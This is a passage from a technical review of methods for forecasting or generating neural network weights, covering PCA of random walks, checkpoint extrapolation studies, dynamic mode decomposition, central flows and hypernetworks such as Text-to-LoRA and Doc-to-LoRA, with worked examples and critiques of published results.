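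Some of this similarity is unavoidable, because most runs start near uniform guessing and end near the correct labels. But the paths also bend away from the most direct route in similar ways. *An Analytical Characterization of Sloppiness in Neural Networks* (2025) attributes the low dimension to the task, because the same pattern appears in linear networks, which are simple enough to analyse mathematically.

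These results are encouraging for forecasting a network's behaviour but much less useful for forecasting its weights, because very different weights can give the same predictions. For example, reordering the hidden units in a layer, along with their connections, changes the weight matrices but not the predictions (permutation symmetry).

### Random walks also look low-dimensional

The argument that weights are predictable usually relies on PCA of the checkpoints from a single run. The first few components typically account for most of the variance, and a plot of the first two shows a smooth curve.

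Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein (2018), in *PCA of high dimensional random walks with comparison to neural network training*, showed that a random walk, which has no preferred direction, gives the same result. They proved that for a long walk in a space with many more dimensions than steps, component k accounts for a share of the variance equal to

6 / (π²k²).

The table gives the values of this formula.

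| Component | Share of variance | Total up to this component |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60.8% | 60.8% |
| 2 | 15.2% | 76.0% |
| 3 | 6.8% | 82.7% |
| 5 | 2.4% | 89.0% |
| 12 | 0.4% | 95.1% |
| 66 | 0.01% | 99.1% |

A simulated walk of 1,000 steps in 10,000 dimensions matched the formula closely.

Variance is concentrated in the first few principal components because each position is the sum of all the steps so far. Neighbouring positions are therefore close together, and slow swings are much larger than fast ones, so PCA finds the slowest swing first. Over n steps, the position along component k follows the curve cos(πkt/n), so the first component moves smoothly from one end of its range to the other. Plotting the first component against the second gives a parabola, which is easy to mistake for directed movement.

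Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein then examined a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet for 150,000 steps. Its variance was spread across the components much as in a random walk, except that the first component accounted for more of it, especially at the end of training. They describe this as a random walk with drift.

A PCA plot can therefore provide evidence of drift if the first component accounts for clearly more than 61% of the variance, but it cannot show that the path is predictable. The best forecast for a pure random walk is no change, however smooth its plot looks. PCA also computes its directions from the whole path, whereas a forecaster has to choose them using only the earlier part. A better test is to compute the main directions of recent movement and measure how much of the later movement lies along them.

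### Measuring how much recent movement reveals

Fanqi Wang and colleagues ran this test, among others, in *Measuring Structured Predictability in Neural Training Dynamics*, from August 2026. At a chosen checkpoint, they compared the last five updates with the movement over the next five checkpoints, where an update is the change from one checkpoint to the next. Their main measures are:

- **Sign agreement:** the share of weights whose future movement has the same sign as their latest update. Random steps give 0.5.
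- **Residual ratio:** the share of the future movement's length that remains after subtracting the best combination of recent updates. If all recent updates point along (1, 0) and the future movement is (3, 4), the best combination is (3, 0). That leaves (0, 4), which has length 4 out of 5, so the ratio is 0.8.
- **Forecast cosine:** the cosine between the predicted and real movement, as in the first section. The forecasts repeat the last update, extend a line for each weight, or use dynamic mode decomposition, a method described below.

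The residual ratio is the smallest error that any combination of recent updates could achieve, divided by the error of predicting no change. A ratio of 0.8 means that even a forecaster who knew the best coefficients would reduce that error by only 20%.

The image data came from 30 CIFAR-10 runs of 50 epochs each, covering every combination of five architectures and six optimiser settings. The language data came from public Pythia checkpoints between step 7,000 and step 129,000. The main analysis covered models with 70, 160 and 410 million weights, and an extended one covered sizes from 14 million to 1.4 billion. The prediction horizon for images was five epochs, or 10% of a run. For Pythia, Wang and colleagues recorded horizons from one to 14 checkpoints, but the main results use five, which is 5,000 steps or 3.5% of a run.

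### Slight persistence in images, slight reversal in language

Wang and colleagues separate large weight matrices from small vectors such as biases and normalisation weights. In one vision transformer's matrices, sign agreement late in training was about 0.545 with plain SGD. If the movements follow a bell curve, sign agreement and cosine are related by

sign agreement = 1 − arccos(cosine) / π,

and 28 of the 30 image runs fit this formula well. A sign agreement of 0.545 corresponds to a cosine of only 0.14. Agreement was higher, at 0.58 to 0.73, with SAM, an optimiser that favours flat regions of the loss. It was close to 0.5 with Muon.

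Sign agreement in Pythia's matrices fell below 0.5, with lows of 0.426 in the 70-million-weight model and 0.424 in the 160-million-weight model. In the 410-million-weight model, it was about 0.44 in mid-training and rose to almost 0.49 late in training. By the formula above, 0.426 corresponds to a cosine of −0.23. Extending a line through the last two checkpoints would therefore tend to move the weights slightly the wrong way, and leaving them unchanged would be more accurate.

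Noise around a slowly changing value would explain the reversal. If a weight fluctuated around a fixed value, with independent noise at each checkpoint, an unusually high value would tend to come after a rise and before a fall. Sign agreement would then be one third. Pythia lies between this case and a random walk. Such noise would also explain why averaging snapshots in GradReason worked much better than extrapolating them.

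The language and image runs differ in checkpoint spacing, optimiser, length and the number of times the model sees each example, so they don't show that language training is inherently less predictable than image training. Wang and colleagues avoid comparing the levels of predictability directly.

When Wang and colleagues split the image classifiers' matrices into groups of 16 weights, the median residual ratio was 0.815. Five random directions in a 16-dimensional space would leave a ratio of √(11/16), or 0.829, so recent updates were barely more informative than random directions.

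In the 70-million-weight Pythia, groups of 32,768 attention weights had a median ratio of about 0.995 near step 20,000. Five random directions would give a ratio of 0.9999, so the updates have some real structure, but using it could reduce a forecast's error by only about half a percent. This limit applies to rules that combine the main recent updates in the same way for every weight in a group, as straight-line extrapolation does. The limit does not rule out NiNo's speedups, because NiNo can treat each weight differently and uses checkpoints that are closer together.

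### Where the predictable weights are

The small vectors were more predictable than the matrices, with higher sign agreement in 29 of 32 comparisons and a higher forecast cosine in all 32. But they make up only about 0.1% of the weights in the image classifiers and 0.06% in the 70-million-weight Pythia, so predicting them perfectly would still leave almost all of the network to train.

Some parts of the weight matrices are predictable. When Wang and colleagues grouped the image classifiers' weights by their role in the network, about 6% of the groups had clearly lower residual ratios than expected by chance. In Pythia's feed-forward layers, which process each token separately, a predictable group typically stayed predictable for only one checkpoint. Groups in the attention layers stayed predictable for longer, with a median of five checkpoints in the 70-million-weight model and two in the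 160-million-weight one.

Larger Pythia models developed these patches later. Wang and colleagues looked for rows of the attention matrices with a residual ratio below 0.7. Such rows became common in at least one layer by step 20,000 in the 70- and 160-million-weight models and by step 48,000 in the 410-million-weight model. At their peak, they made up 42% of one layer in the 70-million-weight model and 43% in the 410-million-weight one. In the 1.4-billion-weight model, they made up at most 3% of any layer by step 128,000, though the share was still rising. A forecasting method that relied on these rows would become usable latest in the models that are most expensive to train.

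The number of predictable groups also depends on the definition of chance. By one measure, the count in the 70-million-weight Pythia fell from 51 to 3 between steps 19,000 and 20,000, although the median residual ratio hardly changed. The count fell because the chance level changed. Wang and colleagues estimated that level by shuffling weights between groups. About 1% of the weights had started to make large movements together, and shuffling spread them across the groups, which made the random groups look predictable too.

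### Predictable movement can be useless

Weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly at each step, made training much more predictable. With the strongest setting on one vision transformer, sign agreement approached 0.90 and the residual ratio fell to about 0.28. This happened because, at the initial learning rate, that setting shrinks each weight by about 4% per epoch, a steady movement that any forecaster can extend.

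Accuracy was 70.7% with the strongest weight decay and 75.5% with half as much. Across optimisers, runs with higher sign agreement also tended to have lower test accuracy, with a median rank correlation of −0.71 over the five architectures, though each correlation rests on only four to seven runs. A high cosine is therefore a poor guide to how much useful training a jump could replace.

### Koopman methods and dynamic mode decomposition

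A forecaster can try to learn the rule that produces each weight's path instead of extending the path itself. Koopman theory makes this easier by turning a nonlinear system into a linear one with more variables. Suppose x halves at every step and the next value of y is 0.5y + x². The x² makes the rule for y nonlinear. But if we treat z = x² as a third variable, z falls to a quarter of its value at every step, and the next value of y is 0.5y + z. All three rules are now linear, so forecasting many steps ahead takes only repeated matrix multiplication.

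The difficulty with Koopman methods is finding suitable extra variables, and a neural network's training might need infinitely many. *Optimizing Neural Networks via Koopman Operator Theory* (Dogra and Redman, 2020) used these methods to predict the weights of fully connected networks accurately over part of training. It left larger classes of networks and longer stretches of training to future work.

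Dynamic mode decomposition (DMD) is a practical way to fit the linear rule from data. It fits a matrix that maps each recorded update to the next one, then applies that matrix repeatedly to forecast later updates. The weight in the first section that rose from 0.10 to 0.14, 0.16, 0.17 and 0.175 had updates of 0.04, 0.02, 0.01 and 0.005. DMD fits a multiplier of one half to these updates and forecasts a weight of 0.1798 five steps later. Kamarthi and Pittner's exponential gives the same forecast, but it requires choosing the curve in advance. With many weights, DMD can also represent oscillations and dependencies between the weights' movements.

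In the image runs, Wang and colleagues used DMD and the straight-line rule to pick out weights whose latest movement was likely to continue. DMD was more reliable, but with five past updates DMD can find at most four patterns, however many weights the network has.

DMD also increasingly underestimated how far Pythia's matrices would move. By the end of the measured period, its predicted movements were typically 13% to 38% as long as the real ones. Noise may explain this too, since a rule fitted to mostly random updates can predict little of each update from the one before.

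### Central flows and the edge of stability

A more successful equation for training uses the loss function itself. *Understanding Optimization in Deep Learning with Central Flows* (Cohen, Damian and colleagues, 2024) studies training that uses the whole dataset at every step. The weights often oscillate even without batch noise.

Along a direction with curvature S, gradient descent with learning rate η multiplies the distance from the bottom of the valley by 1 − ηS at each step. The weight oscillates with growing size when S exceeds 2/η, which is 200 for η = 0.01. At a curvature of 190, the factor is −0.9, so the weight flips from side to side but gets 10% closer to the bottom with each step. At 210, the factor is −1.1, so the oscillation grows by 10% per step.

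Curvature tends to rise during training until it reaches this boundary. Oscillations then grow, but they lower the curvature, which shrinks them again and keeps training from diverging. The curvature keeps returning to the boundary, a regime researchers call the edge of stability.

The explanation comes from the gradient at a point displaced by x along the steepest direction u:

∇L(w + xu) ≈ ∇L(w) + xS·u + ½x²·∇S(w)

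The middle term changes sign with x, so it averages out over time. The last term always pushes the weights towards lower curvature, because x² is never negative, and the push grows with the size of the oscillation.

The exact oscillations are hard to predict and often chaotic when several directions are unstable. Cohen and colleagues therefore predict only the smoothed path, which they call the central flow. With one unstable direction, it is

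dw/dt = −η [ ∇L + ½σ²·∇S ], where σ² = 2⟨∇S, −∇L⟩ / ‖∇S‖².

Here σ² is the average squared size of the oscillation, and the angle brackets mean a dot product. The formula gives the one value of σ² that keeps the curvature at the boundary. Suppose the downhill direction −∇L is (3, 1) and the curvature rises fastest along ∇S = (10, 0). Then σ² = 2 × 30 / 100 = 0.6, and the curvature term cancels the first component of −∇L, 3. The smoothed path moves along (0, 1), which lowers the loss without raising the curvature.

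Cohen and colleagues tested central flows on six architectures, using part of CIFAR-10 for the image models and an artificial sorting task for the sequence models. The predicted weights generally stayed close to the smoothed path of the real weights over long stretches of training, much closer than the predictions of an equation that ignores oscillation. The predictions also matched the loss curves, but they were less accurate at high learning rates, after large spikes, and in networks with abrupt operations such as ReLU, which replaces negative values with zero. The theory does not yet cover batch noise or momentum, which most large training runs involve.

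Computing a central flow is not a faster substitute for training, because it requires the gradient of the loss, the steepest directions and how their curvature changes at every point along the path. This takes so much computation that the experiments used only small networks. Cohen and colleagues present the method as a tool for understanding optimisers, not for speeding them up.

A forecaster that uses only past weights needs far less compute, but it has no information about the data or the shape of the loss ahead. Two networks could have identical recent weights and then diverge because one starts training on new data. The central flow would predict the difference because it uses the loss.

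The theory does suggest that the smoothed path is a better target for forecasters. In the valley from the start of this section, x alternates between 0.02 and −0.02. Extending a line through two successive values by five steps takes x to −0.22 and raises its part of the loss from 0.02 to 2.42. The average of the two values is zero, which is the bottom of the valley. Averaging estimates only where the smoothed path is now, so a forecaster still has to predict where it goes next.

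### Jumping only when a test allows it

Wang and colleagues tried to accept only the good forecasts while training two small vision transformers on CIFAR-10. Their program replaced a weight with its forecast only if the forecast passed checks on its size and its consistency with the weight's recent movement. One version could change any weight, while the other could change only the small vectors.

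| Network | Ordinary SGD | Any weight eligible | Only vectors eligible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smaller transformer | 74.2% | 74.8% | 75.2% |
| Larger transformer | 74.3% | 75.0% | 75.1% |

Restricting the jumps to vectors gave slightly better accuracy, even though this replaced fewer than 1% of the weights instead of about 24%. But the experiment used only three random seeds, and its baseline, SGD without momentum or weight decay, is weak for transformers. Wang and colleagues did not count the time spent making the forecasts, so there is no evidence that the method saves time.

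McEntire's *Leap+Verify*, from February 2026, instead accepts or rejects a forecast of the whole network by its loss on held-out data. If the forecast is rejected, training continues from the old weights. Before trying a forecast, the method checks whether training is stable enough. Every 50 steps, it runs the same 100 sentences through the model and labels the checkpoint stable, transitional or chaotic according to the cosine similarity between the model's internal activations and those from 50 steps earlier.

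By this measure, training was chaotic at 64% of checkpoints for a 1.5-billion-weight model and at 4% for GPT-2. McEntire concludes that larger models are less often predictable. The evidence for this is weak:

- In mathematics, chaos means that two nearly identical starting points soon lead to very different paths. McEntire compares a single run with its own past, so fast movement along a perfectly smooth path would also count as chaotic.
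- McEntire set the thresholds using GPT-2 and notes that they may not suit larger models.
- McEntire never tried the forecasts at chaotic checkpoints, so the claim that no predictor works there is untested.
- A large model may simply need longer than 2,000 steps to settle.

The learning-rate schedule may also have contributed to the calm phases, since it lowered the rate throughout most of the run and smaller steps change the model's activity less. All five runs of each model used the same schedule, which could help explain why they became calm within 50 steps of one another.

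### How much could Leap+Verify save?

McEntire scored forecasts from saved checkpoints but never continued training from an accepted forecast, so the actual speedup is unknown. The published acceptance rates give a rough upper limit on how many steps could be skipped with one attempt at each saved checkpoint. On the 1.5-billion-weight model, about 12 of the 40 checkpoints in each run were transitional, and 17.8% of the 50-step linear forecasts from them lowered the loss. Accepting those forecasts would skip about 110 of 2,000 steps, or 5.5%. Other jump lengths would skip fewer. For GPT-2, the best of the listed lengths would skip about 33 steps, or 1.7%.

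Even these figures overstate how well the forecasts work, because a forecast can pass the strict test without lowering the loss as much as real training would. If the current loss is 1.640 and five real steps would lower it to 1.635, a forecast with a loss of 1.639 passes, although it achieves only about one step's reduction.

Checking the forecasts also takes time. A training step takes about as long as three forward passes on the same batch, so skipping five steps saves about 15 passes. If 24% of forecasts succeed, the average attempt saves 3.6 passes. Checking each forecast on more than about four batches of held-out text would therefore take more time than the forecasts save.

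The reported losses are suspiciously low. After 2,000 steps of training from random weights, the validation loss on WikiText-103 was 1.62 for GPT-2 and 0.81 for the larger model, which correspond to perplexities of about 5.0 and 2.2. In the NiNo experiments, a model with 111 million weights had a perplexity of about 22 on the same dataset after 14,000 steps. Differences in how the models split text into tokens are unlikely to explain the gap. The evaluation may have counted padding, the filler tokens added to bring short texts up to a fixed length, which are very easy to predict. If so, much of the loss used to accept or reject forecasts would measure how well the models predict padding rather than language.

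### The momentum failure

McEntire's most striking claim is that forecasts based on Adam's internal state fail at every scale. With m and v as Adam's running averages of the gradients and their squares, the printed forecast for K steps ahead is

θ + K · m / (√v + ε),

where ε is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. But Adam subtracts its updates and multiplies them by the learning rate, so the forecast should be

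θ − K · η · m / (√v + ε).

With the study's peak learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁵, the printed formula makes the jump at least 20,000 times too long, and in the uphill direction. This could easily explain the failure. When forecasting five steps ahead, GPT-2's loss rose from 1.64 to 201, far worse than the 10.8 it would get by giving every token the same probability. A correct forecast would move each weight about as far as five ordinary Adam steps do, usually no more than about 0.00025, and it is hard to see how such a small change could cause so large a loss.

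The printed formulas do not always match the experiments. The quadratic rule has a sign error as printed: it multiplies the curvature term by K − 50, but a parabola through the three checkpoints requires K + 50. The printed rule therefore gives exactly the same forecast as the linear rule at 50 steps, yet the two have different acceptance rates there, 13.2% and 17.8%. The mistake could be only in the printed formula, which can be checked against the released code.

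The size of the losses suggests that the code omitted the learning rate too. Until someone repeats the experiment with the correct formula, the original result is not a good reason to reject forecasts based on Adam's state. The repeat should also continue training after each accepted jump and compare the total time with that of an ordinary run that reaches the same loss.

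## Hypernetworks that write weights from a description

A hypernetwork generates a network's weights from a description, such as a sentence about a task, a document or the layout of a network, so it doesn't need an existing training run to continue. It can learn directly from how well its generated weights work, whereas most generators of finished networks learn by imitating a collection of trained weights.

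### Training through the generated weights

Suppose a target network has one weight w and computes w × x. A hypernetwork with one weight h takes a number d describing the task and outputs w = h × d. If d = 2 describes the task of multiplying by 6, and h = 1, the hypernetwork outputs w = 2. For the input x = 1, the target network then gives 2 instead of 6, a squared error of 16.

The slope of this error with respect to w is 2 × (2 − 6) × 1 = −8. Since w = h × d and d = 2, any change in h changes w by twice as much, so the slope with respect to h is −16. A learning rate of 0.1 moves h to 2.6, which brings w to 5.2. If every task is to multiply by 3d, the same update also helps with tasks the hypernetwork has not seen. For example, the task d = 3 needs a weight of 9, and the hypernetwork's output for it has risen from 3 to 7.8.

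Real hypernetworks do the same with millions of weights. When the target is a large language model, its original weights stay frozen. In *Parametric Skills* (2026), for instance, gradients pass through the generated LoRA and update only the hypernetwork's weights.

Alternatively, an engineer can first train a separate network or LoRA for each task, then train the hypernetwork to copy those weights. This penalises every difference from the recorded weights, including differences that don't affect what the network does. For example, the smallest possible LoRA is the product of two numbers, and 2 × 3 and −2 × −3 both give 6. If two recorded adapters for similar tasks use different pairs, copying can push the hypernetwork towards their average, (0, 0), which leaves the model unchanged. Under the task's own loss, both pairs score equally well, so the hypernetwork can learn either.

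### Weights from an architecture

Ha, Dai and Le introduced the term hypernetwork in 2016. Their small network generated the weights for each layer of a larger one from a learned code for that layer, and they trained the small network and the codes together on the task.

Graph hypernetworks use the architecture as the description. A graph neural network processes the target network's operations and connections, and the hypernetwork then generates weights for it. In 2021, Boris Knyazev (who later led the work on NiNo) and colleagues trained one on about a million architectures. It generated all 24 million weights of a ResNet-50, a design absent from its training set, and that network classified about 60% of CIFAR-10 images correctly without further training. On ImageNet, the top-5 accuracy of some generated networks approached 50%. A ResNet-50 trained the ordinary way exceeds 90% on both measures.

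Knyazev and colleagues had a more modest aim for their 2023 version. Their hypernetwork generated starting weights for ImageNet models, and ordinary training was faster from those weights than from random ones. The hypernetwork replaced only the early part of a run, and the base optimiser did the rest.

Language models were an easier target, because a small set of added weights, called an adapter, can change a frozen model's behaviour a lot. *Learning to Generate Task-Specific Adapters from Task Description* (2021) generated adapters from text. *From Instance Training to Instruction Learning* (2024) trained its hypernetwork to match both the weights and the outputs of existing adapters.

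### Text-to-LoRA

*Text-to-LoRA* (Charakorn, Cetin and colleagues, 2025) generates a LoRA from a short description of a task. As *LoRA Adapters On Tap* explains, an existing text model first converts the description into a list of numbers. The hypernetwork combines these numbers with codes that identify a layer and a weight matrix, and outputs the two thin matrices that form the LoRA at that position. It does this for all positions in one pass. The public version adapts two attention matrices per layer at rank 8, so it generates roughly three million numbers for Mistral-7B, the main model in the experiments.

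According to The Decoder's *New method adapts language models without training*, the three versions of the hypernetwork have 55, 34 and 5 million weights. Most of these are in the output layer. The smallest version needs fewer weights because it generates the adapter one rank at a time, reusing the same output layer. Even the largest has about 20 weights for each number it generates, compared with 47,500 for G.pt on MNIST.

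Charakorn and colleagues tried both copying existing adapters and training on the task loss. Copying worked well for tasks that already had an adapter. A hypernetwork trained on nine adapters reproduced their performance on the matching benchmarks. A hypernetwork could also store hundreds of adapters. Sakana AI, the company behind the research, describes this compression as lossy in its summary, *Text-to-LoRA*, but says that performance held up.

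On unseen tasks, The Decoder reports an average of 66.3% for the hypernetwork trained on task loss and 61.8% for the one trained to copy existing adapters. Charakorn and colleagues attribute this to the task loss leading the hypernetwork to group similar tasks together. Separately trained adapters for two similar tasks can lie far apart in weight space, and when they do, a hypernetwork trained to copy them learns little about what lies between them. The researchers also found that training on more tasks improved results on unseen ones.

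The generated adapters averaged 74.0% on eight benchmarks, compared with 75.8% for adapters trained specifically for each benchmark. That gap is small for a method that needs no examples of the new task, although training the hypernetwork required examples from 479 tasks. The hypernetwork did worse when the new task was unlike those or the description was vague.

### Doc-to-LoRA

A later system supplies facts instead of skills. With the hypernetwork from Charakorn, Cetin and colleagues (2026), in *Doc-to-LoRA*, a language model can answer questions about a document that is no longer in its prompt. The method has three steps:

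1. The frozen language model reads the document once, and the system keeps the internal activations from each layer.
2. For each layer, the hypernetwork condenses the activations into eight vectors, however long the document is.
3. Each vector becomes a row of one thin matrix and a column of the other. Together they form a rank-8 LoRA for one feed-forward matrix in that layer.

The system splits a long document into pieces, generates a rank-8 adapter for each, and stacks the adapters, so four pieces give a rank of 32. The main experiments used Gemma-2-2B, for which one rank-8 adapter has about 2.4 million parameters, less than 0.1% of the number in the model itself. The hypernetwork has 309 million parameters.

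Ordinary training can do the same job for one document at a time, through a method called context distillation. The teacher is the model with the document in its prompt, and the student is the same model without it. Training adjusts the student until its token probabilities match the teacher's. The measure of mismatch is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when the two agree. If the teacher gives two tokens 80% and 20% and the student gives them 50% each, the divergence is

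0.8 × ln(0.8/0.5) + 0.2 × ln(0.2/0.5) ≈ 0.19.

Doc-to-LoRA minimises the same divergence, but the gradient continues through the adapter into the hypernetwork. The objective does not use the weights that context distillation would have produced. Meta-training covered about 3.2 million texts, mostly web pages with ten generated questions each.

The table compares Doc-to-LoRA with context distillation on single documents. Each score is a percentage of the model's score when it reads the document, which is truncated if necessary. The times are for making one adapter.

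| Question set | Doc-to-LoRA | Trained on generated questions | Trained on the test question |
|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD (100 examples) | 86.6%, 0.1 s | 65.0%, 631 s | 98.8%, 9 s |
| 2WikiMultihopQA | 85.7%, 0.2 s | 74.5%, 465 s | 90.1%, 40 s |
| QASPER | 53.4%, 0.2 s | 48.0%, 410 s | 94.5%, 41 s |
| MultiFieldQA | 48.1%, 0.2 s | 52.8%, 431 s | 104.1%, 42 s |

The last column is an upper limit, since nobody knows the user's question in advance. Doc-to-LoRA did better than training on generated questions on three of the four sets and was thousands of times faster. That training used 100 questions per document on SQuAD and 25 on the others. Charakorn and colleagues expect that with hundreds or thousands of questions it would do better than Doc-to-LoRA, but take even longer.

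Meta-training, though, takes a lot of compute. Zhong, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Encode Once, Answer Many*, spent about 13,000 GPU-hours retraining Doc-to-LoRA for a 4-billion-weight model with larger adapters. At 631 seconds per document, context distillation could process about 74,000 documents in the same GPU time. The models differ, so the comparison is rough, but the hypernetwork suits a service with very many documents or users who cannot wait ten minutes.

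### A less favourable comparison

Zhong and colleagues retrained Doc-to-LoRA to compare it with their own generator, CLIK, and with another document-to-LoRA system, SHINE. All three generated adapters of the same size and were trained on the same data. They tested the systems on short-answer questions from six datasets and scored the answers by F1, which is high only if an answer contains the right words and few others.

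| Method | Average F1 |
|---|---|
| Document in the prompt | 50.4 |
| CLIK | 30.0 |
| SHINE | 21.2 |
| No document | 16.8 |
| Doc-to-LoRA, retrained | 13.6 |

The retrained Doc-to-LoRA scored lower than the model with no document, although it had still absorbed many of the facts. On SQuAD, its answers contained 79% of the words in the correct answers, compared with 90% when the model could read the document. But Doc-to-LoRA's answers were far too long, even though the prompt asked for only the answer.

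The original Doc-to-LoRA was trained on questions in varied instruction templates, while Zhong and colleagues used plain questions without format instructions. This may explain much of the difference. CLIK was trained on the same plain questions but followed the requested format better, so the design of the hypernetwork matters too. All the generators performed much worse than a model that could read the document.

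Generated adapters can also beat directly trained ones when examples are scarce. *LatentSkill* (2026) turns written instructions for an AI agent into adapters and tests them on ALFWorld, a text-based simulation of household tasks. In unseen settings, the agent succeeded 69.4% of the time with generated adapters and 50.0% with adapters trained separately for each skill. Both methods learned from the same 237 recorded solutions, about 47 per skill, but the hypernetwork had first trained on about 171,000 skill documents.

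Text-to-LoRA, trained on the same recordings, reached only 47.8%, barely above the unadapted model's 47.0%. The hypernetwork in *LatentSkill* was trained on all five tested skills, so the test doesn't measure how well it would handle a new one.

### How performance grows with size

Dhankhar, Baha and Saparov (2026), in *Scaling Laws for HyperNetwork-Based Knowledge Injection in Large Language Models*, measured how much it helps to enlarge the hypernetwork and the target model. They used questions built from a database of more than 22 million facts, such as the capital of Germany. Some questions link up to four facts. For each training question, the hypernetwork normally received four facts, one of them relevant, and generated a rank-4 LoRA for a frozen Qwen2.5 model.

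They varied one quantity x at a time and fitted the final loss with a power law:

loss = a·x^b

The loss falls faster when the exponent b is more negative. With b = −0.1, doubling x lowers the loss by about 7%. The table gives b for ordinary test questions and for reworded questions from three subjects not used in training.

| Quantity varied | Range | Ordinary questions | New subjects, reworded |
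|---|---|---|---|
| Hypernetwork width | up to 1,024 | −0.096 | −0.036 |
| Hypernetwork depth | 1 to 16 layers | −0.088 | −0.042 |
| Facts per example | 2 to 52 | −0.080 | −0.028 |
| Target size, with hypernetwork | 0.5 to 14 billion | −0.226 | −0.107 |
| Target size, with LoRA training | 0.5 to 14 billion | −0.250 | −0.083 |
| Target size, with full fine-tuning | 0.5 to 7 billion | −0.249 | −0.069 |

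Doubling the size of the target model lowers the loss on ordinary questions by about 14%, while doubling the width or depth of the hypernetwork lowers it by about 6%. Dhankhar and colleagues conclude that, with fixed resources, enlarging the target model helps more than enlarging the hypernetwork. Their largest hypernetworks had about 2.5 billion weights, more than the 1.5 billion in the model they adapted.

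A larger target model may also help for a reason unrelated to the hypernetwork. The facts needed to answer the test questions do not appear in the training questions, and a larger model will have learned more of them before the experiment began.

As target size increased, the hypernetwork's loss on new subjects fell faster than the loss from either kind of fine-tuning. Dhankhar and colleagues consider this perhaps their most important result. However, their paper is inconsistent about whether the hypernetwork receives facts at test time. If it does, it has information that the fine-tuned models lack, and the comparison is unfair.

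On ordinary questions, the fitted curves give a 1.5-billion-weight model a loss of about 0.61 with the hypernetwork, 0.56 with LoRA training and 0.47 with full fine-tuning. Full fine-tuning also improves slightly faster as models grow, so the hypernetwork would not catch up at larger sizes.

Sampling many weight updates reduces the need for a large hypernetwork. In *Learning to Predict Distributions over Weight Updates for Test-Time Adaptation* (2026), the hypernetwork generates a distribution of possible updates instead of a single one. Enlarging it from 25 million to 1 billion weights raised accuracy on one model by 4.5 points with one sample, but by only 0.9 points with 64 samples.

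### Generated adapters look different from trained ones

In *Latent Merger*, Yang, Kang and colleagues (2026) compared the weights themselves. They generated adapters for a set of passages with Doc-to-LoRA and SHINE. They also trained adapters directly for the same passages, either to predict the text or to answer questions about it.

*SHINE* (2026) trains its hypernetwork partly by having the adapted model reproduce a document, sometimes when the hypernetwork has seen only the first 70% to 90% of it.

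| Model and method | Length of the change | Average cosine between passages | Share in the strongest direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B, Doc-to-LoRA | 30.2 | 0.144 | 15.5% |
| Gemma-2-2B, trained on text | 5.6 | 0.005 | 0.6% |
| Gemma-2-2B, trained on questions | 3.5 | 0.014 | 1.5% |
| Qwen3-8B, SHINE | 209.4 | 0.888 | 88.8% |
| Qwen3-8B, trained on text | 8.5 | 0.001 | 0.2% |
| Qwen3-8B, trained on questions | 6.1 | 0.025 | 2.6% |

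For the last column, Yang and colleagues wrote each adapter as one long row, stacked the rows, and measured the share of their total squared length that lay along a single direction. They call a high share spectral concentration. Trained adapters for different passages are almost perpendicular to one another, while SHINE's adapters nearly all point the same way. Doc-to-LoRA's adapters are in between.

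The last two columns measure almost the same thing. For n adapters of equal length with an average cosine of c, the strongest direction's share is about c + (1 − c)/n. With 500 passages, this gives 88.8% for SHINE, exactly the measured value, and 14.6% for Doc-to-LoRA. The concentration therefore mostly reflects how similar the adapters are to one another.

A component that is the same for every passage makes up about 89% of the squared length of a typical SHINE adapter. This component cannot encode what a particular passage says, but it may produce a change in behaviour that every passage needs, such as answering from the adapter without asking for the missing text. Zhong and colleagues found something similar in CLIK. When they fixed most of the adapter for all documents and generated 1.47 million of its 21.2 million numbers for each one, average F1 fell only from 30.0 to 26.4.

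Removing the shared direction from a typical SHINE adapter would still not make it like a trained adapter, because the remainder would have a length of about 70, at least eight times that of either kind of trained adapter.

Part of the contrast may come from the trained adapters' starting weights. LoRA training normally starts with random numbers in one of the thin matrices. If each passage had its own random start, the trained adapters would be nearly perpendicular even if they all did the same thing. The training objectives also differed, since Doc-to-LoRA imitates context distillation and neither set of trained adapters did. A closer control would train one adapter per passage by context distillation, all from the same starting weights.

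Yang and colleagues used the similarity of generated adapters to combine several documents into one adapter. They merged the hypernetwork's internal codes before it turned them into weights. For five passages with SHINE, merging the codes with a small trained network gave an F1 of 39.8, compared with 29.5 for the best method that averaged the adapters' weights. Separate adapters for each passage scored 56.8, 17 points higher than the merged adapter.

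### A useful result without the trained weights

Nothing in the geometry suggests that these hypernetworks reproduce the weights that training would have reached, and they aren't trained to. Many different adapters can give the right answers and so achieve a low task loss. RELEX also matched a fully trained model's accuracy with weights far from that model's, but it at least started from the run it was forecasting.

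Generated and trained adapters can also behave differently on questions they were not made for. Charakorn and colleagues gave Doc-to-LoRA a single sentence, "You are a useful assistant," and then asked unrelated questions from SQuAD. With the generated adapter, the model scored 0.096, compared with 0.201 when the sentence was in its prompt and 0.211 with an adapter trained on the sentence by context distillation. Charakorn and colleagues suspect that the hypernetwork learned to treat every question as being about the document, because its training questions always were. Adding unrelated questions to meta-training might fix this.

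These systems are limited for predicting training mainly because they are never given a training trajectory. They have no prediction horizon, so they can't predict the weights at step 500 or continue a run that has gone in an unexpected direction. The version of Text-to-LoRA trained to copy finished adapters learns only from their final weights, and it did worse on unseen tasks than the version trained without them.

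These hypernetworks also mostly change a small part of a model that already has the relevant abilities. Gemma-2-2B can already answer questions about a document in its prompt, so Doc-to-LoRA has to supply only the facts and a way to use them. Generating a whole network is much harder. The networks generated by graph hypernetworks reached only 60% accuracy on CIFAR-10. *On-the-fly Weight Generation* (2026) generates all the weights of a puzzle-solving network from a few worked examples, but it is a proof of concept on ARC-1D, a set of one-dimensional pattern puzzles.

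Hypernetworks can replace many short, similar training runs. Text-to-LoRA came within two points of separately trained adapters, which suggests that much of the training in those runs was repeated. This doesn't show whether a long run from random weights is as repetitive, because the short runs all start from the same capable model.

Recent work has begun to apply hypernetworks repeatedly to the same model. In *vSFT* (2026), a supervisor gives an AI agent feedback in words, and a hypernetwork turns each round of feedback into a further change to the agent's weights. The hypernetwork resembles an optimiser that computes updates from text instead of gradients.

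## Learned optimisers that predict one step at a time

Learned optimisers replace a hand-written formula such as Adam's with a small trained network. They predict only the next step and need a fresh gradient for each step.

### From gradients to an update

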